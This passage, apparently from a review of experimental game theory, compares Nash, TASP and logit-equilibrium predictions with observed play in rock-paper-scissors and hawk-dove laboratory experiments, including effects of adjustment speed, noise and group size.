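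Subjects adjusted their choices in one of four ways. In the slow treatment, a subject's mixture moved gradually towards the point they had clicked, taking ten seconds to cross from one corner to another. In the instant treatment, it jumped there. In two discrete treatments, everyone moved simultaneously every nine seconds, choosing mixtures in one and single actions in the other. Six groups provided data for each combination of game and treatment.

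In the slow treatment, the group average made about a dozen circuits in a typical period. It moved in the predicted direction, counterclockwise in both games and clockwise in a third game, which is the unstable one with the roles of rock and paper exchanged. Under all four kinds of adjustment, the average squared distance from the Nash equilibrium was significantly larger in the unstable game, but always smaller than the 0.187 that the Shapley triangle implies. Logit noise at low precision produces smaller cycles of this kind.

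Play did not settle in the stable game, though. The cycles shrank from period to period, but in the continuous treatments the group average was still about 0.10 from the equilibrium in the last periods.

Average play in the unstable game is close to several predictions. The logit rows are calculated from the payoff table, and the last four rows are the observed averages.

| Unstable game | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
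|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 48.0 |
| TASP | 0.242 | 0.310 | 0.449 | 51.1 |
| Logit equilibrium, λ = 0.2 | 0.216 | 0.281 | 0.503 | 48.7 |
| Logit equilibrium, λ = 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.326 | 0.474 | 49.0 |
| Slow | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.1 |
| Instant | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.8 |
| Discrete, mixtures | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 49.7 |
| Discrete, single actions | 0.205 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 50.7 |

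Cason and colleagues conclude that the TASP predicts average play better than Nash equilibrium does, and in three of these four treatments it is closer. They did not compare it with the logit equilibrium, which is a stronger rival than Nash equilibrium. With λ = 0.2 the logit equilibrium is much closer than the TASP to the slow treatment, and with λ = 0.1 it is closer to the discrete treatment with single actions. The logit equilibrium has the advantage of a free parameter, but like the TASP it also predicts more paper than Nash equilibrium does, so the choice frequencies are poor evidence for cycling.

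The payoffs are better evidence, because the logit equilibrium of this game pays at most about 49 at any precision, and subjects earned more than that in the instant and discrete treatments. This is presumably because they bunched together on one action after another and so tied more often, and a tie pays 60.

### Noise, speed and small groups

Large adjustment steps can produce persistent cycles even in a stable game, so such cycles don't necessarily contradict the theory. The stable game's equilibrium becomes unstable when steps exceed about 0.3 at λ = 0.2, or about 0.1 at λ = 0.5. Cason and colleagues simulated the process and found that the distance from equilibrium rises with the step size. They had expected effective steps to be smallest in the slow treatment and largest in the discrete treatment with single actions, and the observed cycle sizes followed nearly the same order.

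They acknowledge that they worked out this explanation after collecting the data. Nobody measured the steps or the precision independently, and with both free, the model can match a wide range of cycle sizes in either game. The size of the cycle in a single game is therefore weak evidence for the explanation. Comparisons between games are more informative, because the same people using the same screen presumably have similar noise and speed in both. In the unstable game, the simulated distance was larger for the same step and precision, and the subjects' distance was larger under every kind of adjustment. The direction of rotation and the split between hawks and doves also don't depend on fine-tuning, as long as choice is precise enough.

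Small groups are a separate problem, because the differential equation describes a very large population. In a group of eight who choose single actions, each switch moves the average by one eighth. If all eight randomised with the Nash probabilities (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the squared distance between the group's average and equilibrium would average (1 − 3/8)/8 ≈ 0.078, about 40% of what the Shapley triangle implies. Cason and colleagues describe a study by Moshe Hoffman and colleagues that had this problem. It used 30 groups of eight and 100 rounds of simultaneous play. In two of three rock-paper-scissors games, the distance from equilibrium was about what chance would produce. It was larger only in the game where a win paid 0.1 and a loss cost 1.

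Chance also affects the hawk–dove results. With groups of 12 and two thirds hawks overall, one group will on average have 15 percentage points more hawks than the other at any moment by chance alone. Because the groups are labelled by which is more hawkish, this difference looks like a split. Averaging over the last minute removes some of it, but Oprea and colleagues found that many subjects specialise in one action, so a group that happens to get more habitual hawks will stay more hawkish. Some of the 0.293 gap at k = 0.6 may therefore be luck in how the groups were formed. The 60-point gap in the two-population periods is too large for that explanation, and the same halves showed no such gap when everyone played together.

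Evidence for stability also has to be specific to a learning rule. Arigapudi and Heller (2025), in *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics*, show that two populations can keep mixing if people revise their actions based on payoffs they have experienced, even though the mixture is unstable under both the logit and replicator dynamics. Oprea and colleagues' subjects could see at a glance what their opponents were doing and what they earned, which suits the logit model better than a setting where people know only their own results.

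Outside these small games, *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2020) tested a market model whose only Nash equilibrium has sellers charging different prices. With one set of parameters, the equilibrium should be stable under adaptive learning, and observed prices were close to it. With the other set, it should be unstable, and prices were higher than predicted, though still within the range of the equilibrium distribution.
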